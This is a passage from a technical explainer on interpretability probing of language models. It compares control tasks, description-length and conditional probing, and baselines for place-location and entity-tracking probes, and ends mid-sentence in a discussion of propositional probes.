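They trained one probe on the activations and another on the simplified version, and compared how many bits of uncertainty each left about the label. They did this for parts of speech in eleven languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. One of their two control functions replaced each activation with the word's fastText vector, a static embedding. The other replaced it with a vector that started out random and changed only as the probe trained, so at the start it identified the word and carried no other information.

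| Language | Gain over fastText, bits | Gain over word identity, bits |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 |

BERT beat word identity in all eleven languages but beat fastText in only five. In Turkish, it did much better than word identity but worse than fastText. Comparing BERT with word identity alone therefore credits it with information that static embeddings also contain. On dependencies, BERT beat fastText in every language, but by no more than 12% of the total uncertainty.

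The true gain can't be negative, because simplifying an activation can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, which can make information harder to extract from BERT's activations than from fastText vectors. They argue that researchers should try to define this ease of extraction precisely, since a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language. As shown earlier, a perfect probe for a city's location would show no gain over a baseline that identifies the city, so conditioning on a baseline is useful for such facts only with limited probes.

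Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that the two approaches, controlling the labels and controlling the activations, are equivalent as long as the control is random. A fastText vector isn't random, so this equivalence doesn't make a comparison with fastText redundant.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on the smallest version of GPT-2. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. It places 200 trainable vectors before the text, and GPT-2 itself predicts the label. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset.

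| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Selectivity | Reset: real tags | Reset: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Resetting GPT-2 lowered control accuracy for all three methods, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the neural network. The random labels were no harder and the probe had the same design, but it could less easily tell words apart from their activations. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful, or that the model represents each word distinctly. Distinct representations are to be expected in a model that has learned about many places and people.

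In these results, two common baselines also point to opposite conclusions about the trainable prompt. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. But it learns almost nothing from the reset model, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it extracts what GPT-2 has learned and contributes little of its own. This evidence is not conclusive either. A prompt works through GPT-2's own layers, so resetting them may simply break the method, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

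In ELMo, an untrained layer made words easier to memorise, whereas resetting GPT-2 made them harder to memorise. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The information that randomising removes depends on which weights a researcher resets.

Belinkov describes another control, developed with Ravichander and Hovy, that acts on the language model. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so knowing the property did not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Repeating the experiment for geography would mean training a large language model on text in which location never matters.

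### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) kept the random labels but replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. In its setup, Alice has a list of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending that label takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. With 45 equally likely tags and no probe, each label takes about 5.5 bits.

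Bob also needs the probe. In what they call the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the resulting probabilities to send the next block. They train again on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has the whole list. With K possible labels, a first block of t₁ labels and p_i for the probe trained after block i, the total cost is

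L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

If a probe learns a general rule from a few examples, the labels in later blocks take few bits to send, but a probe that has to memorise every word still needs many bits for words it hasn't yet seen. The other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits.

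Voita and Titov applied both to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a network with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits. Sending all 950,028 tags without a probe would take about 5,200 thousand bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
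| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe is more accurate with random tags than with real ones, so its selectivity is negative. But the random tags take about 1.7 times as many bits to send. The variational method, which removes units the probe doesn't need, left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word embeddings was higher for random tags in eight, whereas the code was always shorter for real tags.

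Code length also ranks the two layers Hewitt and Liang compared differently than selectivity does. Real tags take fewer bits to send from the first layer than from the second, but a linear probe is more selective on the second. The rankings differ because selectivity falls when words are easy to identify, even if the real tags are also easier to read, and the code length for real tags isn't penalized in this way. Code length was also more stable than accuracy, which ranked the two layers differently depending on the random seed.

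This makes description length a better tool than selectivity for comparing representations, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar names. If each name occurs once, knowing the random location assigned to one name doesn't help encode the next, so the control labels can't be compressed. Any representation with useful information about location, including static embeddings, would beat that control. A more informative test would compare the code length of the real locations given Llama-2's activations with their code length given static embeddings. This would show which representation makes location easier to learn, but not whether that representation contains a map.

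### Controls designed for one confound

Researchers can test a suspected confound directly by building a control's random labels around it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for a probe on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied individual activations from a model's written-out reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately, then trained a linear probe to predict from each activation whether the model would answer correctly after the copy.

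Activations from earlier in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas made two controls for this. In the origin control, every activation at a given position gets the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting the position. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels.

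The table shows the average AUC over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position control is the more useful of the two because it shows how high a probe can score from position alone. For LLaMA, that score is 0.052 above chance, compared with 0.336 for the real labels, so position explains little of the result. Other confounds are still possible, such as the kind of token at each point in the reasoning. An activation taken at a digit may be more likely to encode the answer than one taken at a comma.

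Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested probes on tasks absent from the probes' training data. For these tests, they dropped the origin control, because the random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another and a control probe can't transfer them. Assigning random locations to city names causes the same problem when the probe is tested on new names. The within-position control still works on new tasks because it leaves the success rate at each position as a real pattern for the probe to learn.

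For places, the obvious confound is the country. The table applies the same designs to longitude, with three cities from each of two countries.

| City | True longitude | Shuffled across all cities | One random value per country | Shuffled within country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omsk | 73.4 | −86.8 | 24.0 | 104.3 |
| Tomsk | 85.0 | 104.3 | 24.0 | 73.4 |
| Irkutsk | 104.3 | −96.0 | 24.0 | 85.0 |
| Nashville | −86.8 | 85.0 | 139.0 | −96.0 |
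| Louisville | −85.8 | 73.4 | 139.0 | −86.8 |
| Tulsa | −96.0 | −85.8 | 139.0 | −85.8 |

Liétard and colleagues' control shuffles coordinates across all cities, so a probe can't learn to predict them for new names. Shuffling only within countries keeps each city in the right country but removes information about where in that country it lies. A researcher would do this separately in the training and test sets, then train a new probe. If its R² stayed close to the original probe's, the original score would be no evidence that the activations encode where a city lies within its country.

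Overall R² is not very sensitive for this comparison, because country accounts for about 96% of the variance in latitude in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. Shuffling within countries would lower even a perfect score only from 1 to about 0.96. The correlation within countries is more sensitive, since it should be close to zero after shuffling. Repeated shuffles would show how much it differs from zero by chance.

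Giving each country one random longitude tests whether the arrangement of countries comes from the model or from the probe. If Llama-2 represents countries only as unrelated directions, a probe can learn random longitudes as easily as true ones, and should do about equally well with either on new cities in the countries it was trained on. If the model already places neighbouring countries close together, the true longitudes should be easier to learn, especially for a probe with few weights or few training examples. Running the same comparison on static embeddings would show whether any advantage for the true longitudes goes beyond word associations.

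Researchers could apply the same two controls to spelling. Many names end in the same token, such as "ville" or "County". A researcher could assign one random location to all names that share a final token, to see how easily the probe reads that token. A researcher could also shuffle the true locations among those names, to see how much of the score the token could explain.

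## How can the information in the words be subtracted from a probe's score?

Control tasks change the labels. A researcher can instead keep the true labels and measure how well a second probe does with only the words, using a baseline input B such as static vectors for the words in a name. Three common ways to compare this probe with one on the activations φ can give very different answers.

### Three kinds of subtraction

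The simplest method is to train one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtract their scores:

Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

Perf is any measure of performance, such as accuracy or R². Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this baselined probing. Their objection is that it penalises the activations for lacking information that the baseline has. They propose giving the baseline to both probes:

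Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros fill the space where the activations would go. In this method, called conditional probing, the activations only have to add information that the baseline lacks.

Residualisation changes the activations instead. The researcher fits a linear map M that predicts the activations φ from the baseline B, subtracts the prediction, and trains a probe on the remainder, φ − MB.

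An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose a text contains only nouns and verbs. Words that are usually nouns make up half the text and words that are usually verbs make up the other half, but each word takes the opposite role in 10% of its occurrences. The activation is a single number, which is 1 when a word that is usually a verb appears as a noun, −1 when a word that is usually a noun appears as a verb, and 0 otherwise.

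A probe that receives only the word's identity predicts its usual role and is right 90% of the time. A probe that receives only the activation gets the exceptions right and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is 10% + 45% = 55%. A probe with both inputs is always right. The R² values treat a noun as 1 and a verb as −1.

| Probe's input | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 90% | 0.64 |
| Activation | 55% | 0.10 |
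| Both | 100% | 1.00 |
| Activation after residualisation | 100% | 0.36 |

Baselined probing gives 55 − 90 = −35 points, which wrongly suggests that the activation adds no information to the words. Conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = +10 points, which equals the share of occurrences that a probe gets wrong from the words alone.

The 100% accuracy after residualisation is misleading. The average activation is −0.1 for usual nouns and 0.1 for usual verbs. Subtracting these averages changes the activation from 0 to 0.1 for a usual noun in its normal role, and from 0 to −0.1 for a usual verb in its normal role. The subtraction has put the word's usual role back into the activation, with its sign reversed, and a classifier can detect it.

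R² avoids this problem if the probe is linear. The remainder has no linear correlation with the baseline, so their scores add up:

R²([B; φ]) = R²(B) + R²(φ − MB)

In the example, 1.00 = 0.64 + 0.36. Residualisation and conditional probing therefore measure the same gain in R² for linear probes, apart from the effects of limited data and any penalty on large weights. If the score is accuracy or the probe is nonlinear, a good score on the remainder may still come from the words.

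### Information that a probe can use

As shown earlier, mutual information can't separate activations from a baseline if both identify the city. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define an alternative that counts only what a stated family of predictors can extract. If V is the family, such as all linear probes, the uncertainty about Y given an input R is

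H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y|R) that any f in V can achieve

Here f(Y|R) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct answer. V-information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to several inputs, so that conditional probing estimates

I_V(φ → Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, φ)

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to explain how V-information differs from mutual information. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. Anyone else can use only the plain text, so decryption creates V-information for them without adding any mutual information.

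The layers of a language model may also make information easier to extract. The name "Novosibirsk" already determines a longitude, but a linear probe can't calculate it from the numbers that identify the name's tokens. If the probe can read the longitude from a later layer, the model has made it more accessible. This increases the V-information without changing the mutual information.

V-information depends on which predictors the family V contains. If V contains every possible function, V-information becomes mutual information and the problem returns. Xu and colleagues prove that if V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target, up to the choice of units. The R² of a linear place probe therefore already measures V-information.

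The family of predictors must also allow a predictor to ignore any of its inputs, which a linear probe can do by setting weights to zero. In theory, extra information then never reduces the score. Not every way of combining predictors guarantees this. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined activation probes with separate language-model classifiers. Many combinations beat both parts, which suggests that the parts had complementary information, but adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B made one probe much worse.

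Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues defined their gain as a conditional quantity but estimated it by baselined probing, with separate probes for BERT and the static vectors. This offers another explanation for the negative results Pimentel and colleagues found in languages such as Turkish. BERT's activations may have added information from context while making some of the word's own information harder to read.

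### What deep layers lose

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer seemed better at grammar than its second only because words are easier to identify there. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes, using ELMo's word embeddings (layer 0) as the baseline. The table shows the gains over this baseline, in bits, for layers 1 and 2.

| Property | Baselined, first / second | Conditional, first / second |
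|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Type of named entity | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of that lead came from information that the word embeddings already contained.

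The methods differ more clearly in the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base. These gains for the 17 tags are calculated from the uncertainties that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| RoBERTa layer | Baselined gain, bits | Conditional gain, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the baselined gain falls by a fifth, but the conditional gain falls by only 3%. The deeper layers mostly lose information that the word alone provides and keep information from context. Conditioning also narrows the differences between layers for dependencies, but doesn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

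### The gain for Llama-2's places

Barenholtz did the equivalent of conditional probing for places and historical figures by appending static vectors to the activations. The two sets of vectors first had to be on a similar scale, because ridge regression penalises large weights and would otherwise favour the set with larger values. The table gives R² for names absent from training, and the gain is the score with both inputs minus the score with GloVe alone.

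| Model and target | GloVe | Activations | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

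Baselined and conditional probing agree here to within 0.01, unlike in the invented example. The activations already contain almost everything a linear probe can use from GloVe, so appending GloVe to them hardly improves the score.

Residualisation gives a similar result. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything a linear map could predict from static vectors, and the R² for predicting coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static embedding. The removed part held at most a third of the variance in the activations. The amount of variance removed doesn't explain the drop, because removing random directions with the same total variance made almost no difference, and neither did repeating the procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong place.

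So a linear probe can get a good deal of information about latitude from Llama-2 that it can't get from GloVe. But a gain of 0.41 doesn't show that this information takes the form of a map. Llama-2 differs from GloVe in its training text, training objective, architecture, vector size and use of context, and Barenholtz notes that the comparison can't separate their contributions. Richer word associations could account for some of the gain, and so could identifying the entity a name refers to.

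Country membership could account for nearly all of it. Barenholtz found an R² of about zero after removing country membership. By the equation above, that is roughly what the activations would add to a probe that was already given the country.

A small gain wouldn't rule out a map either. Subtraction discounts all the information the baseline shares with the activations, even if the model stores that information differently. An error-free map would score 1, so it could gain at most 0.53 over GloVe. It could gain only 0.04 over a country label, which scores 0.96 for latitude.

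### What each baseline removes

The table compares baselines by what they account for. The last column gives the R² for latitude that remains for Llama-2-7B after accounting for each baseline, calculated from Barenholtz's results. For the country label, this is the score after residualisation, and for the others it is the probe's R² minus the baseline's.

| Baseline | What it accounts for | What it leaves out | Latitude remaining |
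|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the training labels | The typical answer | All information in the name | 0.88 |
| Layer 0, last token | The final word fragment and its learned associations | The rest of the name | 0.39 |
| GloVe, average of words | Typical associations of each word | Which entity the words refer to | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | Associations of the correct entity | Processing of the name in context | 0.10 |
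| True country | Country membership | Position within the country | 0.01 |
| Untrained network | Token identity and random mixing of tokens | Anything learned in training | – |
| Bag of words | Words that go with a label in the probe's training data | Word order and associations learned elsewhere | – |

Nothing about Llama-2 changes from row to row, so a reported gain means little unless the researcher names the baseline.

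An untrained network has the same architecture as the language model but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) obtains false findings from a randomised BERT, including a sentiment probe that does better than chance. The title refers to a similar false finding in a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for testing so many locations.

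It recommends running the same analysis on many randomised networks. If k of N networks score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

With 100 networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. A p-value that low shows that training made a difference, but not how large the difference was or what the model learned. The paper also recommends that researchers report which kind of randomisation they used.

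A network with fully random weights still preserves some information about its input. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in trained and random versions of three models. The average AUC was 0.80 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for its random version. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.84 trained and 0.68 random. The paper attributes the random networks' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random processing. For place names, a random baseline would detect a shared token like "County", but it would have no learned association between "Novosibirsk" and "Siberia".

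Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers restores some of those associations, which makes the baseline stronger. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested randomised Pythia models with and without their trained embeddings. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, and measured how well automatic descriptions of the features predicted where those features were active. Both randomised versions scored much closer to the trained models than to a control designed to score at chance.

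Untrained networks can also do well because of repetition in the dataset. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for probing grammar and meaning. In one part-of-speech dataset, 98% of the test items also appeared in the training data with only one label, so a probe could memorise their labels. Removing these items lowered a linear probe's accuracy from about 97% to 82% on trained BERT, but from about 62% to 17% on an untrained copy.

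The trained model's lead therefore grew from about 34 points to 64, but only about 4,000 unusually difficult words remained. The filter didn't always help. On one filtered dataset, linear probes predicting whether two words were grammatically linked scored 64% with trained BERT and 63% with the untrained copy. For place probes, splitting the data by name already prevents this kind of memorisation, so an untrained network would probably be a weak baseline.

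For whole sentences, the usual baseline is a bag of words. TF-IDF, the most common version, counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that appear in few texts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used it to check a probe that assigned descriptions to one of ten emotions. The probe got 63.6% right at layer 11, compared with 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. TF-IDF got 54.6% right and a probe on layer 0 got 54.5%, so the layer 11 probe beat each of them by about nine points.

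A bag-of-words baseline can also be too weak. It learns only from the probe's labelled examples, whereas the language model has already learned which words have similar meanings. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.84 after training on 500 labels and 0.90 after about 5,000. Researchers who used only the smaller set would credit the activations with information that was available from the words. On sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" reverse a word's usual meaning, activations reached 0.97 and TF-IDF 0.83.

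Using several baselines reduces the risk of choosing a weak one. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 user queries with misleading wording to test probes on Llama 3.1 8B that classify what a query requires. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers using short word sequences or another neural model's sentence embeddings.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's best score and treats a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats every baseline. This rule would reject the activation in the noun-and-verb example, which scored only 55% but resolved every exception. But it can also favour the probe, because the highest score among many layers may be partly due to chance.

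### When the baseline identifies the entity

The strongest possible baseline for words would be a code that identifies each city, with a separate column for Novosibirsk, Omsk and every other place. A linear probe on this code is the lookup table described earlier. It scores 1 on cities from its training data, so activations can't add anything. On new cities it scores about 0, so subtracting its score removes nothing from the activation probe's score. The measured gain therefore depends on how the researcher splits the data.

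Limiting the probe changes this, because it may not be able to use everything in the baseline. Suppose each of the 39,585 world places has a random code of 4,096 numbers, as many as a Llama-2-7B activation. The code identifies the place, but a linear probe could use it to memorise only about 10% of the variance in latitude, as calculated earlier. A more flexible probe could decode the identity and look up the latitude, so the activations would show no gain over the codes. With the linear probe, a gain would show that Llama-2's activations are better organised for reading latitude than arbitrary labels. But static vectors are too, so the gain wouldn't show that the organisation goes beyond word associations.

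For a fixed fact such as a city's location, each choice of baseline and probe tests a different hypothesis. A GloVe baseline tests whether the activations add anything to typical word associations, and a country label tests whether they add anything to country membership. A complete identity code with a flexible probe tests nothing, because the city's identity already determines its location and the activations can't add to that. This problem doesn't arise for properties that can change while the entity stays the same, such as the city a person is currently visiting, because the person's identity doesn't determine the answer and the activations can add information from the rest of the text.

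## Does the probe follow the facts when the name stays the same?

A probe that gets Novosibirsk's location right could be relying on the name, because the city doesn't move. But if one text puts a carton of milk in the fridge and another puts it on a shelf, a probe that only recognises the word "milk" must get one of them wrong. Researchers have run tests of this kind with beakers, boxes and made-up people, whose properties a language model can learn only from the text it is given.

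### Milk in the fridge, milk on the shelf

Consider two short texts:

- Ann put the milk in the fridge and the book on the shelf.
- Ann put the book in the fridge and the milk on the shelf.

The texts contain exactly the same words, so the average of their static word vectors is the same. Each text then continues with "Then she looked for the milk" or "Then she looked for the book", and the probe uses the activation at the last word. The object has to appear again at the end because most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at its first mention can't reflect anything that comes later.

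Suppose a perfect probe outputs 1 for the fridge and −1 for the shelf. Let u be the object's usual place (1 for milk, −1 for the book) and d the place that the text describes. The probe's output is then roughly

output = a + αu + βd

where α measures how far the probe follows the name and β how far it follows the text. If every combination is equally common, α is half the difference between the average outputs for milk and for the book. Similarly, β is half the difference between the average outputs for the fridge and for the shelf. The table shows two invented probes.

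| Text | Correct output | Probe with α = 0.6, β = 0.3 | Probe with α = 0.3, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk in the fridge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Book on the shelf | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Milk on the shelf | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Book in the fridge | 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The two probes give identical outputs when everything is in its usual place. If the training texts never put milk on a shelf, only the sum of α and β affects the training error, so training can't favour one probe over the other. The first probe gets both unusual arrangements wrong and the second gets both right, although a third of the second probe's response still comes from the name. This test is fairer to a genuine location code than leaving out a country or continent, because both places appear in the training data.

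A high β still has more than one explanation. In these texts, a probe could succeed even if the activation only recorded which place was mentioned soon after the object's name. A stricter test describes an event without stating its consequences.

### Beakers and text games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran such a test on BART and T5, two language models from 2019. Each text in their first dataset, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers, as in "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The probe has to give each beaker's final contents. The second dataset, TextWorld, consists of text adventure games. If the player takes a key from a chest, the chest becomes empty, but the text may not mention this.

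They first trained the models further on each dataset to predict what comes next, then froze them. The probe turns every possible fact into a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 1 red", and runs it through the same model to get a vector. For Alchemy, it averages the activations over the beaker's description at the start of the text, applies a linear map, and picks the fact whose vector matches best. That description can carry information about later events because the BART and T5 encoders read in both directions. For TextWorld, the probe averages over all mentions of an object and labels each fact true, false or unknown.

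The table shows the percentage of beakers or objects for which every fact was right, and the percentage of texts for which the whole state was right. For the two models without pre-training, it gives the best result from several designs.

| Predictor | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
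| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, no further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, no further training | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Trained on the dataset only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The whole-state scores make the simple rules look worse than they are. The rule that nothing changed gets no Alchemy state entirely right, presumably because the instructions always alter at least one beaker, but it gets 62.7% of individual beakers right. T5 improves on that by only 12.8 points.

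The other 37.3% of beakers changed, so the initial description gives the wrong answer for them. Even if T5's probe was right about every unchanged beaker, its extra 12.8 points must come from changed ones, which means it was right about at least 12.8/37.3, or 34%, of those. The same calculation gives a minimum of 6% for the network with random weights. So T5's activations contain information about what happened to the beakers, though the probe misses much of it.

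Li and colleagues also considered whether words shared by the text and the facts could explain the scores. "You close the chest" shares words with "the chest is closed", but not with the equally important fact that the chest is no longer open. In TextWorld, only about half of the actions share words with any of the facts they change. This rules out simple word matching, but a predictor trained directly on the sequence of words could learn that "close" means "not open". The network with random weights is only a rough substitute for such a predictor.

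Another control had the probe read one object's state from the mentions of a different object. In Alchemy, this lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld, where the probe might read the chest's state from mentions of an old key, it lowered T5's accuracy for individual objects only from 94.6% to 93.2%, on a set of objects chosen for this comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that information about an object is roughly local to its own mentions. The Alchemy result supports this well, but the TextWorld result is consistent with a description of the whole scene being available at many words.

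A model may not act on a state even when a probe can decode it accurately. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models' own predictions and got different results from the probing studies. The paper suggests that the models either don't capture the state or don't use it.

### What is in Box 1?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a state probe with one that only detects whether the text mentions an object. Their texts describe seven boxes, then objects being added, removed or moved. In one example, the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0. A watch then goes into Box 1, a jar comes out of Box 2 and the apple moves to Box 1. The text ends "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

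They wanted to know whether models update a record of all the boxes as they process the text, or collect the facts about one box only when queried about it. They trained three kinds of linear probe on the activation at the final "the", with a separate probe for each of the 100 possible objects. The table shows the results for CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 Meta model trained further on code.

| Probe | What it predicts | What a list of the words would reveal | Accuracy on mentioned objects |
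|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Whether the object appears in the text | The full answer | High |
| Local | Whether the object is in the box asked about | Which objects are candidates | Nearly 0.9 |
| Global | Which box the object is in, if any | Which objects are candidates | Below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12 |

The mention probe is a useful control because it shows that the final activation still carries information about objects in other boxes. The activation encodes that the text contains a clock, but the global probe usually can't be used to identify which box the clock is in. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect information about the relevant box at the end and don't keep a running record of every box.

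The local probe's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because most of the objects in a text are not in the box asked about. Tang and colleagues put chance at about 0.5, but in the example, only three of the nine objects mentioned are in Box 1, so answering "not in the box" every time would be right for 67% of them. Recall (the share of objects in the box that the probe detects) and precision (the share of its detections that are correct) are more informative than accuracy. The table gives all three scores for local probes at different tokens.

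| Token | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in a description of a change | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the final question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, but the probe at the final "the" detects twice as many of the right objects and makes far fewer false detections. This is evidence that the model gathers the contents of a box only once they are needed to continue the text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Tang and colleagues trained the probes at the earlier box numbers only on the last layer, and the information could be easier to read in a lower layer.

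The failure of the global probe is also hard to interpret because CodeLlama was bad at the task. With the same kind of prompt, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one change to that box, and 28.5% after two. A model that gives so many wrong answers probably doesn't have an accurate record for a probe to find. Llama-3.1-70B did better but was still unreliable, at 28.8% and 56.3% with empty boxes included. A model could also have the information without ever collecting it in one activation, by leaving the facts about each box at separate tokens for its later layers to look up.

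Tang and colleagues found a shortcut that could also mislead state probes. When an object is removed from one box, the models tend to mark it as removed from every box. This always gives the right answer in the standard dataset, where each object is in only one box. The researchers wrote new texts in which the shortcut fails, such as one with a hat in Box 3 and an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should still be in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out in 84% of these cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each contained a pill and one pill was removed, CodeLlama also left out the other in 56% of cases.

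A probe trained on the standard texts could appear to track where the hat is when it only detects whether the word "hat" appeared in an instruction to remove something. Changing the facts breaks the link between the hat and its usual box, but the changes can introduce new patterns. Testing the probe on texts with duplicate objects or failed removals would show whether it depends on those patterns.

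### People who exist only in the prompt

Another approach is to use names that aren't tied to any particular fact. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) wrote texts about two people, each with a randomly chosen country, job and favourite food. Alice may live in Laos in one text and Peru in the next. Across the dataset, the name gives no information about the country. They probed Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

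Their method has two parts. The first consists of linear probes that detect names, countries, jobs and foods at each token. These probes only need to recognise that a token is "Laos" or "Alice", so on their own they show little more than a mention probe does. The second part works out who goes with what. It relies on earlier evidence that an activation is roughly the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the pair it belongs to:

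activation of "Alice" = f(Alice) + b(pair 1)

activation of "Laos" = g(Laos) + c(pair 1)

Feng and colleagues looked for a small set of directions along which the vectors b and c are similar only when they belong to the same pair. For each country, job or food that the first probes detect, they pick the name whose activation is most similar to that item's activation along those directions.

To find the directions, they averaged out the difference between the two pairs, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes to the activations of a name and a country would together make the right answer more likely. Unlike an ordinary probe, the pairing directions were not fitted to a list of correct pairings, so the objection that the probe supplied the structure is weaker here. However, they did use texts with known pairings to estimate the difference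 they averaged out.

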